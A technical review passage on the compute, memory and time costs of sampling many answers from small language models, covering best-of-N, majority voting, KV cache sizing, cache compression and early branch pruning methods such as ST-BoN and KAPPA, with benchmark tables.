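|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3–86.2% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.0–87.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 500 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 50.0–56.7% |

The MATH-500 row contains direct evidence of over-optimisation. With 500 branches, a cut-off of 0.3% removes only the answers that appear once, and this alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%. Averaging doesn't protect against an inflated score when only one branch gives the answer.

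Discarding rare answers also limits the hidden errors in Huang and colleagues' bound. If an answer has a probability of at least α, its score can't be off by more than ε/√α, because a larger error would push the mean squared error above ε². But a cut-off can also remove a right answer that is rare. On AIME, the two highest cut-offs lowered accuracy to 50.0%.

On AIME, best-of-N solved 16 of the 30 problems and the vote solved 11. The advantage of best-of-N is plausible but not certain, because even if it solved every problem the vote solved plus five more, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. When Di and colleagues increased the number of branches from 100 to 2,000 on AIME, accuracy with best-of-N tended to fall.

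A reward model that works for mathematics may not work elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues tested ST-BoN, a method that stops weak branches early, they also tested ordinary best-of-N with Math-Shepherd-7B, a process reward model trained on math. The generators were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 3 to 50 branches. The reward model helped on MATH, but its results were unstable and sometimes worse than a majority vote on TheoremQA (applying theorems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). Wang and colleagues then tried two other process reward models with Llama-3-8B. The three reward models differed little, and their ranking varied by subject.

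### Counting the scorer

Di and colleagues' 53.3% on AIME was achieved with a 4-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter scorer. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the generator's weights take about 8 GB and the scorer's about 14 GB. If both models process the same number of tokens, scoring takes about 64% of the arithmetic. Generating and scoring 500 answers then takes as much arithmetic as generating about 1,375 answers without scoring, so a majority vote over 500 is not an equal-compute baseline. Di and colleagues also ran a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, for which a 7-billion-parameter scorer would do more than 80% of the arithmetic.

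Another reason to count the scorer is that it may contribute much of the mathematical ability. In an extreme case, a program that lists every integer from 0 to 999 could replace the small model on AIME, and the scorer could be a strong model that solves each problem itself and gives the top score to the matching integer. The pair would be as accurate as the strong model, although the program contributes no mathematical ability. A real scorer contributes less, but the pair's accuracy doesn't show how much it contributes. Running a model of the scorer's size as a generator on the same questions would help to estimate this.

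Wang and colleagues include the reward model's weights when they measure memory use. They note that the extra memory matters less with a 70-billion-parameter generator, because the reward model is small by comparison. With a small generator, the reward model can double the memory needed for weights, or more than double it. Yin and colleagues' selector also roughly doubles this memory, since it adds a 7-billion-parameter backward model to generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

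Some pairs do stay within 8 billion parameters in total. Phi-3-Mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-RM have about 6.8 billion together, and this pair improved the most on MATH in Huang and colleagues' tests. However, it had a budget of 8,192 answers per question, so it needed a lot of computation despite its small size.

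## What N branches cost in tokens, memory and time

Sixteen branches generate about sixteen times as many tokens as one branch, but they rarely take sixteen times as long, and on some hardware they don't fit in memory. Different papers on sampling report resource use in tokens, memory, time or money. A method can look efficient on one of these measures and inefficient on another.

### Counting tokens

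N branches with an average length of L tokens generate N × L tokens. The token cap is only an upper limit on L. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) capped answers at 32,768 tokens in its repeated-sampling experiments, but they averaged only 14,000 to 16,000. At 15,000 tokens each, sixteen branches generate 240,000 tokens, less than half what the cap allows.

The question adds very little to this total. All branches start from the same text, so the software can process it once and reuse the result. Figures in *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) put the average MATH-500 prompt at about 90 tokens. Processing it sixteen times instead of once would add 1,350 tokens, or about 0.6% of the total.

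### The cache that each branch needs

In each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token. The key determines how much weight the token gets at later steps, and the value is what it then contributes. Neither changes once the token is in the text, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. This store is the KV cache, and its size per token is

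$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen lists 28 layers and eight key-value heads for Qwen3-0.6B, with a head size of 128. Each number usually takes two bytes, so the keys and values for one token take 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes, or about 115 kB. One branch of 32,768 tokens takes 3.76 GB, about three times the size of the model's 1.2 GB of weights. Sadhukhan and colleagues give 3.5 GB for the same cache because they count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. Sixteen such branches take 60 GB, which is most of the memory of an 80 GB data-centre GPU.

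The table compares six small models. The weights are estimates from the nominal number of parameters at two bytes each.

| Model | Weights | Cache per token | One branch of 32,768 tokens | Sixteen branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 115 kB | 3.8 GB | 60 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | 147 kB | 4.8 GB | 77 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3 GB | 29 kB | 0.9 GB | 15 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 GB | 57 kB | 1.9 GB | 30 GB |
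| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.6 GB | 12 kB | 0.4 GB | 6 GB |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 GB | 33 kB | 1.1 GB | 17 GB |

Qwen3-8B has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache per token is only 29% larger. In Qwen's published configuration, the larger model has the same number and size of key-value heads as the smaller one, so its cache grows only with the number of layers, which rises from 28 to 36. The weights also grow roughly with the square of the layer width, which rises from 1,024 to 4,096. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters adds about 18% to the cache in the Qwen3 family and 55% in the older OPT family. They conclude that small models are less efficient than they look, a claim that depends on the comparisons at equal resource use below.

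A small model can have a small cache, though. The distilled 7B model needs half as much per token as Qwen3-0.6B because it has fewer key-value heads. Newer designs reduce it further by letting the cache grow in only some layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 24 compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which the table leaves out. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* gives the same pattern for the 0.8B version, where the cache grows in 6 of 24 layers, so sixteen long branches and the weights fit in about 8 GB. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model of about 7 billion parameters in which 27 of 32 layers keep only the latest 128 tokens. This cuts the growth of the cache from 131 to 20 kB per token.

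Branches can share the part of the cache that stores the question. This saves almost no memory for a 90-token math problem, but it matters when the prompt is long. In *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommendation system, the input makes up most of each sequence, so caching a separate copy of it for every sample would have taken up most of the cache memory. With one shared copy, peak memory was only about 17% above that of a baseline that doesn't preload the candidate items.

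Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that reusing a cached prompt changed the generated text for 34% to 47% of prompts across three models, though in principle it should leave the answers unchanged. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, because 1.1% to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right.

### The *Kinetics* cost model

The 20,000th token of an answer costs more than the tenth, because the model has to read a much longer cache to produce it. A token count ignores this difference. Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore built a cost model with the following quantities:

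- N is the number of branches, L_in the length of the question and L_out the length of each answer, both in tokens.
- P is the number of parameters.
- D is how many numbers the cache holds per token. For Qwen3-0.6B, this is 57,344.
- r is the number of query heads that share one key-value head. Query heads compare the current token with the stored keys, and Qwen3-0.6B has two for each key-value head.
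- I is the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

The arithmetic for N answers is

$$C_{\text{comp}}=2PNL_{\text{out}}+2rNL_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D+rNL_{\text{out}}^2D$$

The first term is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every generated token. The others cover attention, meaning the comparison of each new token with the question and with the answer so far. The number of bytes read from the cache is

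$$C_{\text{mem}}=2L_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D+NL_{\text{out}}^2D$$

The question's term has no N because the branches share that part of the cache and read it together. Multiplying the bytes by I converts them into equivalent operations, which Sadhukhan and colleagues call eFLOPs:

$$\text{eFLOPs}=C_{\text{comp}}+I\times C_{\text{mem}}$$

The *Kinetics* project page sets I to 562.5 for Nvidia's B200 GPU, and equates 100,000 trillion eFLOPs with 22 seconds of a fully used B200. (The page also calls D the head dimension, but the formulas only work if D is the whole cache per token.)

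The number of reads grows with the square of the answer length because the model reads about t earlier tokens to write token t. For an answer of L tokens, this adds up to 1 + 2 + … + L, or roughly L²/2 reads. Branches never read each other's caches, so N branches take only N times as many reads as one.

The next table applies the model to Qwen3-0.6B with a 100-token question. Arithmetic and cache reading are in trillions of eFLOPs.

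| Answers | Tokens generated | Arithmetic | Cache reading | B200 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15,000 tokens | 15,000 | 44 | 7,354 | 1.6 s |
| 2 of 15,000 tokens | 30,000 | 88 | 14,612 | 3.2 s |
| 1 of 30,000 tokens | 30,000 | 140 | 29,224 | 6.5 s |
| 16 of 15,000 tokens | 240,000 | 706 | 116,218 | 26 s |

Generating one answer of 30,000 tokens takes twice the resources of two answers of 15,000 tokens each, even though the token count is the same. Nearly all of those resources go to reading the cache, so counting only arithmetic would miss most of the total.

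Average length can understate cache reads for the same reason. Two answers of 5,000 and 25,000 tokens average 15,000, but generating them requires 44% more cache reads than generating two answers of 15,000 tokens each. Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore estimate the average squared length from their samples instead of squaring the average length.

Adding the time for arithmetic to the time for reading assumes that the hardware does them one after the other. Sadhukhan and colleagues tried taking the larger of the two instead, as if they overlapped perfectly, and got similar results. They also leave out the time to read the weights, because a busy server reads them once for a large batch of answers. This simplification matters more for small models. They acknowledge that on a personal computer with one user, reading the weights can take the most time.

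### Why time grows more slowly than N

A GPU can generate the next token of every branch in a single step. It reads the weights once per step, however many branches there are, and then reads each branch's cache. The table shows the total data read for answers of 15,000 tokens when all branches run together, ignoring the short question.

| Model | Branches | Weights read | Cache read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
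| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 18 TB | 13 TB | 31 TB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 18 TB | 206 TB | 224 TB |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 240 TB | 17 TB | 257 TB |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 240 TB | 265 TB | 505 TB |

If memory reads limit speed, sixteen branches take about seven times as long as one with Qwen3-0.6B, but only twice as long with Qwen3-8B. The increase is smaller for Qwen3-8B because the branches share the reading of the weights, and the larger model has more weights to read. Qwen3-8B is still slower than Qwen3-0.6B with either one branch or sixteen.

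With short answers, the cache hardly matters and extra branches add little time. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on one H100 GPU with answers of at most 256 tokens. A single answer took 1.83 seconds, and a batch of 128 took 2.82 seconds, or 54% longer. These answers were to separate prompts, but branches of one question share the weights in the same way.

Answers can be generated side by side only until their caches fill the memory. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. The model's weights take about 16 GB, and the rest had room for four answers of 8,000 tokens or two of 16,000. With two answers, the GPU generated about 40 tokens per second in total. At that rate, generating sixteen answers of 16,000 tokens for one question would take eight rounds and about 1.8 hours.

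Larger GPUs also run out of room for the cache, but only with more or longer branches. Verma found that an H100 running Qwen3-14B had room for 245,088 tokens of cache. By division, that is enough for 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. Beyond the limit, the software may make some branches wait, or drop a branch's cache and recompute it later, which takes time but adds no tokens to the answers.

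The wait also depends on the longest branch, since a vote or ranking over all N answers can't finish before that branch ends. Suppose 5% of a model's answers run to the token cap, perhaps because of repetition loops. With sixteen branches, the chance that at least one does so is 56%. A branch that runs to 32,768 tokens also reads about 7.5 times as much cache as one of 12,000. This is one reason to stop weak branches early, and the measurements below with 5 to 20 branches show how much memory that can save. On a busy server, other requests can use the space that finished branches leave, so the main effect of a long branch is to delay the user rather than to waste GPU capacity.

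Measured times also depend heavily on software and batch size. Verma ran the same 256 GSM8K prompts through Qwen3-8B on the same type of GPU in three ways. The Hugging Face library generated 24 tokens per second with one request at a time and 654 with batches of 32. The serving program vLLM, which manages batches itself, reached 13,393, more than 500 times the slowest rate. Times from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same software and batch size.

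### Shrinking the cache and reading less of it

Researchers have tried two ways to reduce memory use and reading time in existing models. Eviction deletes some of the stored tokens, which reduces both. Sparse attention here means keeping every token but reading only some of them at each step, which reduces reading time but not memory use.

*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The uncompressed model scored 47.0%.

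| Method | Frees memory? | 2× compression | 3× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Yes | 44.0 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| TOVA | Yes | 45.0 | 40.1 | 20.2 |
| Quest | No | 45.1 | 44.7 | 39.9 |
| DMS | Yes | 46.9 | 46.5 | 42.3 |

H2O and TOVA delete the tokens with the lowest attention weights from the cache. They were made for much longer texts, so GSM8K is a hard test for them. Quest stores the whole cache plus a small index, but reads only the parts that seem most relevant. DMS, Łańcucki and colleagues' own method, trains the model to choose which tokens to delete, and delays deleting them so that later tokens can still use them.

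The savings can be used for longer answers or more branches. With the same amount of cache reading, DMS raised the scores of three distilled reasoning models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by an average of 11.5 points on AIME 2024 and 2.3 on MATH-500. At the same answer length, 8× compression lowered scores by about 3.5 points on average, so the gains come from the extra tokens.

In *Random Attention*, Wang and colleagues keep the whole question and evict other tokens at random, separately in each key-value head. This matched the best of four more elaborate methods on most tasks, and generated 32% to 43% more tokens per second than that method because it computes no scores. Random eviction probably works because reasoning models repeat the intermediate results they still need. The question appears only once, and when the random rule could also evict it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500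 fell from 87.4% to 45.9%.

Even 87.4% is well below the 93.9% the same model scored with its full cache. Deleting about three quarters of the cache made room for roughly four times as many branches in the same memory, but each branch was less accurate. A benchmark score measured with a compressed cache therefore shouldn't be used as the original model's score. At 2× compression, the loss was small for all the methods tested.

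*ReasonAlloc* capped each branch's cache at 1,024 tokens on the RTX 4090. The GPU could then generate eight 16,000-token answers at once instead of two, and total speed rose from 40 to 219 tokens per second. At that speed, the sixteen answers would take about 20 minutes instead of 1.8 hours.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested a form of sparse attention that divides the cache into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the current token. For a 15,000-token answer, ordinary attention reads an average of 7,500 earlier tokens per step. Reading at most 1,024 cuts this to about a seventh, not counting the work of finding the right blocks. They estimated that the method would raise Qwen3-0.6B's throughput about 26 times on a server with eight H200 GPUs. They based the estimate on measurements of individual layers and assumed batches of 2,048 or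 4,096 sequences, so a user with sixteen branches should expect a much smaller gain.

They also report that sparse attention reached the same coverage on AIME 2024 with 8.58 times fewer resources. But they chose the best cache limit and number of branches for each problem after seeing which combinations succeeded. A real user couldn't do that, so the saving is better read as an upper limit.

### Peak memory, memory traffic and price

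Sixteen answers can take very different amounts of memory and time depending on whether they are generated all together or one after another. The table below compares the two for sixteen 15,000-token answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The last row assumes a memory read rate of about 8 TB per second, as implied by the B200 figures above, and no other delays.

| Measure | All together | One after another |
|---|---|---|
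| Tokens generated | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Peak cache memory | 27.5 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Cache read in total | 206 TB | 206 TB |
| Weights read in total | 18 TB | 288 TB |
| Shortest possible time | 28 s | 62 s |

Peak memory determines whether a procedure fits on a given GPU, while total memory traffic is a closer measure of how long it takes. Łańcucki and colleagues report peak memory as the largest number of tokens in the cache at any moment, and memory traffic as the number of cached tokens read over the whole run. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model processing 256 sequences at once, reading the cache took more than 90% of the time at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Cache reads approximate time well in that setting, but not for a single answer on a home computer, where reading the weights takes much of the time.

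The price per token depends on how busy the provider keeps the GPU. At a rental rate of $4 an hour, generating a million tokens with Qwen3-8B in Verma's tests cost $7.96 when requests ran one at a time and $0.109 when they ran in batches of 128. Letting vLLM add new requests as others finished cut the price to $0.063 but raised latency from 2.82 to 6.54 seconds. These prices cover only the GPU and apply only if it always has work.

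Longer answers also take more chip time per token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the same stock of AI chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a large open model, depending on how much text each request contains. Given this 40-fold range, multiplying a token count by a fixed chip time per token underestimates the time that long answers take.

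## Stopping weak branches early, and a test on two small models

If a selector could identify a losing branch after 50 tokens, a user could avoid most of the overhead described above. Two methods from 2025, ST-BoN and KAPPA, are designed to do this using values the model already computes during generation. Both finish only one branch, so their extra tokens are worthwhile only if the early choice is better than a random one, which takes no more tokens than generating a single answer.

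### How ST-BoN chooses a branch

ST-BoN (Self-Truncation Best-of-N) is the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. It borrows the idea behind majority voting, that agreement between branches is a sign of correctness, and applies it long before any branch has a final answer. The method has three steps:

1. Generate N branches in parallel until no two of them have the same text so far. Call this position c.
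2. Let all N branches run for another 20 tokens. At position c and after each further token, find the branch whose internal state is most typical of the group.
3. Keep the branch that was most typical in the largest number of these 21 comparisons, discard the others, and finish it.

The comparison uses the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. For each branch, ST-BoN averages the hidden states over the tokens so far, which gives one list per layer, from h₀ at the input to h_L at the last layer. It then reduces this path through the layers to a single number:

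$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_L-h_0\rVert}-\frac{\text{angle}(h_l,h_{l+1})}{\text{angle}(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how far the state moves between neighbouring layers, and the second how much it turns, each relative to the whole path. A branch's score is its average squared difference from the others, and the lowest score wins:

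$$s_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(F_i-F_j)^2=\frac{N(F_i-\bar F)^2+\sum_j (F_j-\bar F)^2}{N-1}$$

The second form follows from expanding the square around the average F̄. Its last sum is the same for every branch, so ST-BoN picks the branch closest to the average. One outlier can shift that choice. If five branches have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the average is 1.52 and the method picks 1.3, although the median is 1.2.

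In an example from Wang and colleagues, five branches all differ at token 18, so the method chooses one at token 38 of an answer that runs to 359 tokens. It isn't obvious that a typical state this early should predict a right answer. They tested the choice on questions that some but not all of five branches got right, grouped by the number of right branches. If two of the five are right, a random pick succeeds 40% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ST-BoN did clearly better than a random pick. Comparing the branches' wording or only the last layer's states gave results close to random.

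Accuracy rose quickly as the window lengthened to 20 tokens and more slowly after that. On MATH it kept rising, probably because it is harder to judge a longer solution from its opening words.

### ST-BoN's memory formula and results at equal cost

The cache of full best-of-N peaks at N branches of length T. ST-BoN peaks either when it still has N branches or at the end of the one it finishes. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the share of cache memory saved as

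$$R=1-\max\left\{\frac{E[c]}{E[T]},\ \frac{1}{N}\right\}$$

where E stands for the average over a dataset. With c = 18 and T = 359, the saving is 80% for five branches and 95% for 20. However, the formula leaves out the 20-token window, during which all N branches keep running. With the window included, 20 branches peak at 38/359, or 10.6%, of the full cache, and the saving falls to 89%. The preprint gives a reduction of over 90%, and the version that Wang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives over 80%.

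These percentages exclude the weights. Qwen2.5-7B needs about 57 kB of cache per token, so 20 answers of 359 tokens take about 0.4 GB, compared with 14 GB for the weights. Removing nine tenths of that cache barely reduces total memory use. At 15,000 tokens per answer, the 20 caches would take about 17 GB, and stopping 19 branches early could allow the job to fit on a GPU that would otherwise run out of memory.

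In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues include the model's weights in peak memory. They calculate a method's resource use by dividing its peak memory and its time by those of greedy decoding, then multiplying the two ratios. ST-BoN with 20 branches had about the same resource use as a majority vote over five complete answers and scored more than 2 points higher on several benchmarks. ST-BoN used less than twice the resources of greedy decoding to reach an accuracy that the majority vote needed about seven times greedy decoding's resources to match, and best-of-N with a reward model about ten times. The published version reports a gain of 3 to 4 points at equal resource use, and 70% to 80% lower resource use at equal accuracy.

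With the same number of branches, ST-BoN scored slightly below full best-of-N on MATH. Its advantage there comes from starting more branches with the same amount of compute.

### How KAPPA scores and removes branches

KAPPA, the KL-Adjusted Pruned Path Algorithm, drops branches one at a time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Chain-of-Thought Pruning with Latent Informativeness Signals*, divide it into a draft, a scoring period and a continuation. In the draft, each branch writes its own opening until all N differ, as in ST-BoN. KAPPA then scores every remaining branch after each token, using three signals:

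- Divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities p are from q, the probabilities it gives when it has seen no text at all. The formula is D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the vocabulary. KAPPA uses the change in D from one token to the next.
- Confidence is the probability of the most likely next token.
- Entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), is large when the probability is spread over many tokens.

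In the cookie problem, suppose each of the five candidate tokens would have a probability of 0.1% with no preceding text. With the probabilities from the earlier table, D is 5.6. If the model were certain of "6", D would be 6.9. D therefore rises when the model moves from an open choice to a predictable token and falls when it moves back.

Single changes jump around, so KAPPA smooths them. It takes the last 16, splits them into four groups, averages each group and uses the median of the four averages. It then blends the result with earlier ones. Finally, it rescales each signal across the remaining branches, so that each counts relative to its competitors, and combines them:

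$$s=0.7\times\text{divergence change}+0.2\times\text{confidence}+0.1\times\text{entropy}$$

A branch's running score is an average of s that gives more weight to recent tokens.

This score may be unreliable. If each group holds four consecutive changes in D, the intermediate values of D cancel, and the group's average is a quarter of the difference between its last D and the D just before the group. The score then depends heavily on whether a few particular tokens were predictable. Confidence and entropy also usually move in opposite directions, so they partly cancel when added with positive weights. Li and colleagues tuned the weights on training data but didn't test how well the score alone predicts a right answer.

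Branches leave on a linear schedule. Li and colleagues remove the branch with the lowest running score every τ/N tokens, where τ is the length of the scoring period. With five branches and a period of 20 tokens, one would leave after 4, 8, 12 and 16 tokens, and KAPPA would then finish the last one. (The printed formula would remove that one too at token 20, so the program presumably stops at one.)

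The paper gives no value for τ, but its token counts allow an estimate. With 20 branches on MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated about 1,134 tokens on the 19 branches that KAPPA discarded, or 60 per branch, compared with 69 per branch for ST-BoN. Since ST-BoN's window is 20 tokens, the branches must have diverged at about token 49, and KAPPA's scoring period must also be about 20 tokens. The finished answers averaged 914 tokens for ST-BoN and 979 for KAPPA, so both methods make their final choice when only 7% to 8% of the text exists.

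Liang, Huang and colleagues, however, write in *Hidden States as Early Signals* that similarity between branches and model confidence don't reliably indicate how good a branch is. They propose judging each reasoning step from its hidden states instead. *Tracing the Traces* also finds that changes in a model's hidden states strongly predict success. But its signals track the whole course of the reasoning and how it relates to the final state, so they aren't evidence that the first 70 tokens are enough.

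### Cheaper majority votes

The DeepConf method drops the branches in which the model was least confident and takes a confidence-weighted vote over the rest. Li and colleagues point out that many branches still have to run to the end, so it saves less computation than finishing only one.

Li, Zenn and colleagues, a different group from the one behind KAPPA, tested DeepConf on GSM8K with eight branches from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It scored 33.4%, less than 2 points above a plain vote at temperature 1 and well below a plain vote at temperature 0.6.

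Another way to save computation is to stop drawing branches once the vote is decided. In a nine-branch vote between two possible answers, the rest can't change the result once one answer has five votes. Reaching five votes takes 6.2 branches on average if the model gives one answer 80% of the time, and 7.5 if it gives each answer half the time.

Adaptive-consistency and early-stopping self-consistency go further and stop when the answers so far look settled, which saves more but can occasionally change the winning answer. Stopping early requires drawing branches one after another or in small batches. Wang and colleagues note that this gives up much of a GPU's ability to work in parallel. Stopping after six of nine short answers uses a third fewer tokens, but generating six in a row can take several times as long as generating nine side by side.

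Li, Zenn and colleagues use a deterministic method to avoid repeated solutions. It first generates the greedy answer and records every position where more than one token passes a rule such as top-p. It then goes back to the unexplored alternative with the highest probability, counting all the tokens up to that point, and continues greedily from there. The new branch reuses the cache for the text it shares with earlier ones. The method abandons a branch if it repeats ten consecutive tokens of an earlier continuation. More than 85% of the abandoned branches would have reached the same final answer.

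With combined top-p and top-k rules, this method scored 34.8% with two branches, compared with 25.5% for ordinary sampling under the same rules. With eight branches, the lead shrank from 9.3 points to 5.7. Part of the advantage may come from including the greedy answer, but the comparison has no separate score for it. In Yang and colleagues' test, what appears to be the same model solved 39.0% of 200 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding alone.

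### KAPPA's results on two small models

Li and colleagues tested KAPPA, ST-BoN and full best-of-N on GSM8K and MATH-500. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95 and k = 20, and capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. Full best-of-N returned the branch with the lowest perplexity. The first table gives tokens, peak memory and time per question for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Memory | Time | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Memory | Time |
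|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 72.4% | 435 | 1.6 GB | 16.8 s | 29.8% | 919 | 2.0 GB | 37.1 s |
| Best-of-5 | 70.5% | 2,694 | 5.4 GB | 13.1 s | 26.6% | 4,896 | 7.0 GB | 24.6 s |
| Best-of-10 | 69.7% | 5,767 | 7.4 GB | 7.8 s | 25.4% | 9,936 | 10.3 GB | 24.1 s |
| Best-of-20 | 70.4% | 12,281 | 9.0 GB | 11.0 s | 25.2% | 20,053 | 16.2 GB | 14.5 s |
| ST-BoN, N = 5 | 70.3% | 584 | 3.7 GB | 10.6 s | 25.4% | 1,098 | 3.7 GB | 10.8 s |
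| ST-BoN, N = 10 | 69.2% | 851 | 4.0 GB | 5.9 s | 26.0% | 1,428 | 4.1 GB | 22.4 s |
| ST-BoN, N = 20 | 71.3% | 1,522 | 4.7 GB | 12.8 s | 25.6% | 2,228 | 4.9 GB | 11.8 s |
| KAPPA, N = 5 | 71.6% | 557 | 4.0 GB | 11.0 s | 28.2% | 1,078 | 4.1 GB | 11.2 s |
| KAPPA, N = 10 | 71.3% | 774 | 4.6 GB | 9.6 s | 28.0% | 1,398 | 4.9 GB | 22.9 s |
| KAPPA, N = 20 | 70.7% | 1,349 | 6.0 GB | 9.6 s | 27.0% | 2,113 | 6.5 GB | 24.9 s |

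The greedy answer was more accurate than every other setting on both benchmarks, and it used the fewest tokens and the least memory. Compared with best-of-20 on MATH-500, KAPPA used 89% fewer tokens, cut reported memory by 60%, and scored 1.8 points higher. But compared with the greedy answer, it used more than twice as many tokens and scored 2.8 points lower.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding, full best-of-N and three of the pruned settings.

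| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Memory | Time | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 89.8% | 297 | 6.6 GB | 18.5 s | 70.8% | 571 | 6.8 GB | 27.5 s |
| Best-of-5 | 89.5% | 1,532 | 7.7 GB | 15.7 s | 70.4% | 2,917 | 8.9 GB | 23.0 s |
| Best-of-10 | 90.3% | 3,065 | 8.9 GB | 16.3 s | 69.2% | 5,808 | 11.2 GB | 23.4 s |
| Best-of-20 | 91.1% | 7,817 | 11.4 GB | 14.4 s | 69.0% | 14,417 | 15.6 GB | 28.5 s |
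| ST-BoN, N = 10 | 90.1% | 1,041 | 7.3 GB | 9.1 s | 70.8% | 1,409 | 7.4 GB | 25.3 s |
| ST-BoN, N = 20 | 88.9% | 2,233 | 8.3 GB | 12.8 s | 70.6% | 2,593 | 8.5 GB | 25.6 s |
| KAPPA, N = 5 | 88.8% | 522 | 7.3 GB | 6.3 s | 72.2% | 867 | 7.5 GB | 17.9 s |

KAPPA with ten branches scored 89.0% on GSM8K. Li and colleagues suspect that the linear schedule removes promising branches too soon when most branches are good, and they suggest a longer draft or slower removal at the start.

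ST-BoN did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. It never beat the greedy answer by more than 0.3 points on either model, and going from 5 to 20 branches brought no consistent gain. Both studies used the same sampling settings and included Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why more branches didn't help

Perplexity doesn't measure whether the mathematics is correct, so it is a poor way to pick the right answer from 20 candidates. If perplexity were unrelated to correctness, best-of-N would be as accurate as a random pick for every N. The 1.5B model's results were close to that pattern, with scores between 69.7% and 70.5% on GSM8K and between 25.2% and 26.6% on MATH-500.

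Li and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of a single sampled answer. ST-BoN's scores on MATH-500 fall in the same range, so single-try accuracy was probably about 26%. In that case, drawing one sample and keeping it would have matched best-of-20 using about a twentieth of the tokens. The test also can't show whether pruning preserves the benefit of extra branches, because the extra branches didn't help on three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. Majority voting, the baseline that Wang and colleagues used, would have been harder to beat.

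The token cap made the selector's task harder still. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to reason at length, and its greedy answers on MATH-500 averaged 919 tokens with a cap of 1,024. If a share f of the answers hit the cap and the rest averaged m tokens, then

$$919 = 1{,}024f + m(1-f)$$

With m = 700, f is about 68%. It would be below half only if the finished answers averaged more than 814 tokens. The model puts its boxed answer at the end, so nearly all of the 29.8% of greedy answers that were right must have finished. The cap therefore probably cut off between half and 70% of the answers.

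An answer without a final box is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound, but ranking by perplexity doesn't penalize it. If each branch has a 30% chance of finishing within the cap on some question, at least one of 20 branches will almost certainly finish, but a selector that ignores completion will return an unfinished one about 70% of the time. Discarding unfinished branches before ranking the rest would probably have raised the best-of-20 score.

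The reported token totals may include padding, the filler that software adds to finished branches while the longest one is still running. Without padding, the total of 1,003 tokens per branch for best-of-20 on MATH-500 would seem to imply even more unfinished answers. The average length of independent branches shouldn't depend on how many there are, but the total per branch rises from 979 with five branches to 994 with ten and 1,003 with twenty. On GSM8K it rises from 539 to 614, although the selected answers average only about 450. If the extra tokens are padding, pruning saves somewhat fewer tokens than reported.

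### The same model with a larger cap

DeepSeek reports a single-try accuracy of 83.9% for the model on MATH-500, 54 points above the greedy score of 29.8%. DeepSeek's evaluation allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, 32 times as many as Li and colleagues did, and averaged repeated samples at temperature 0.6. Differences in prompts and grading may explain a few points of the gap, since Li and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, but they can't plausibly explain all of it.

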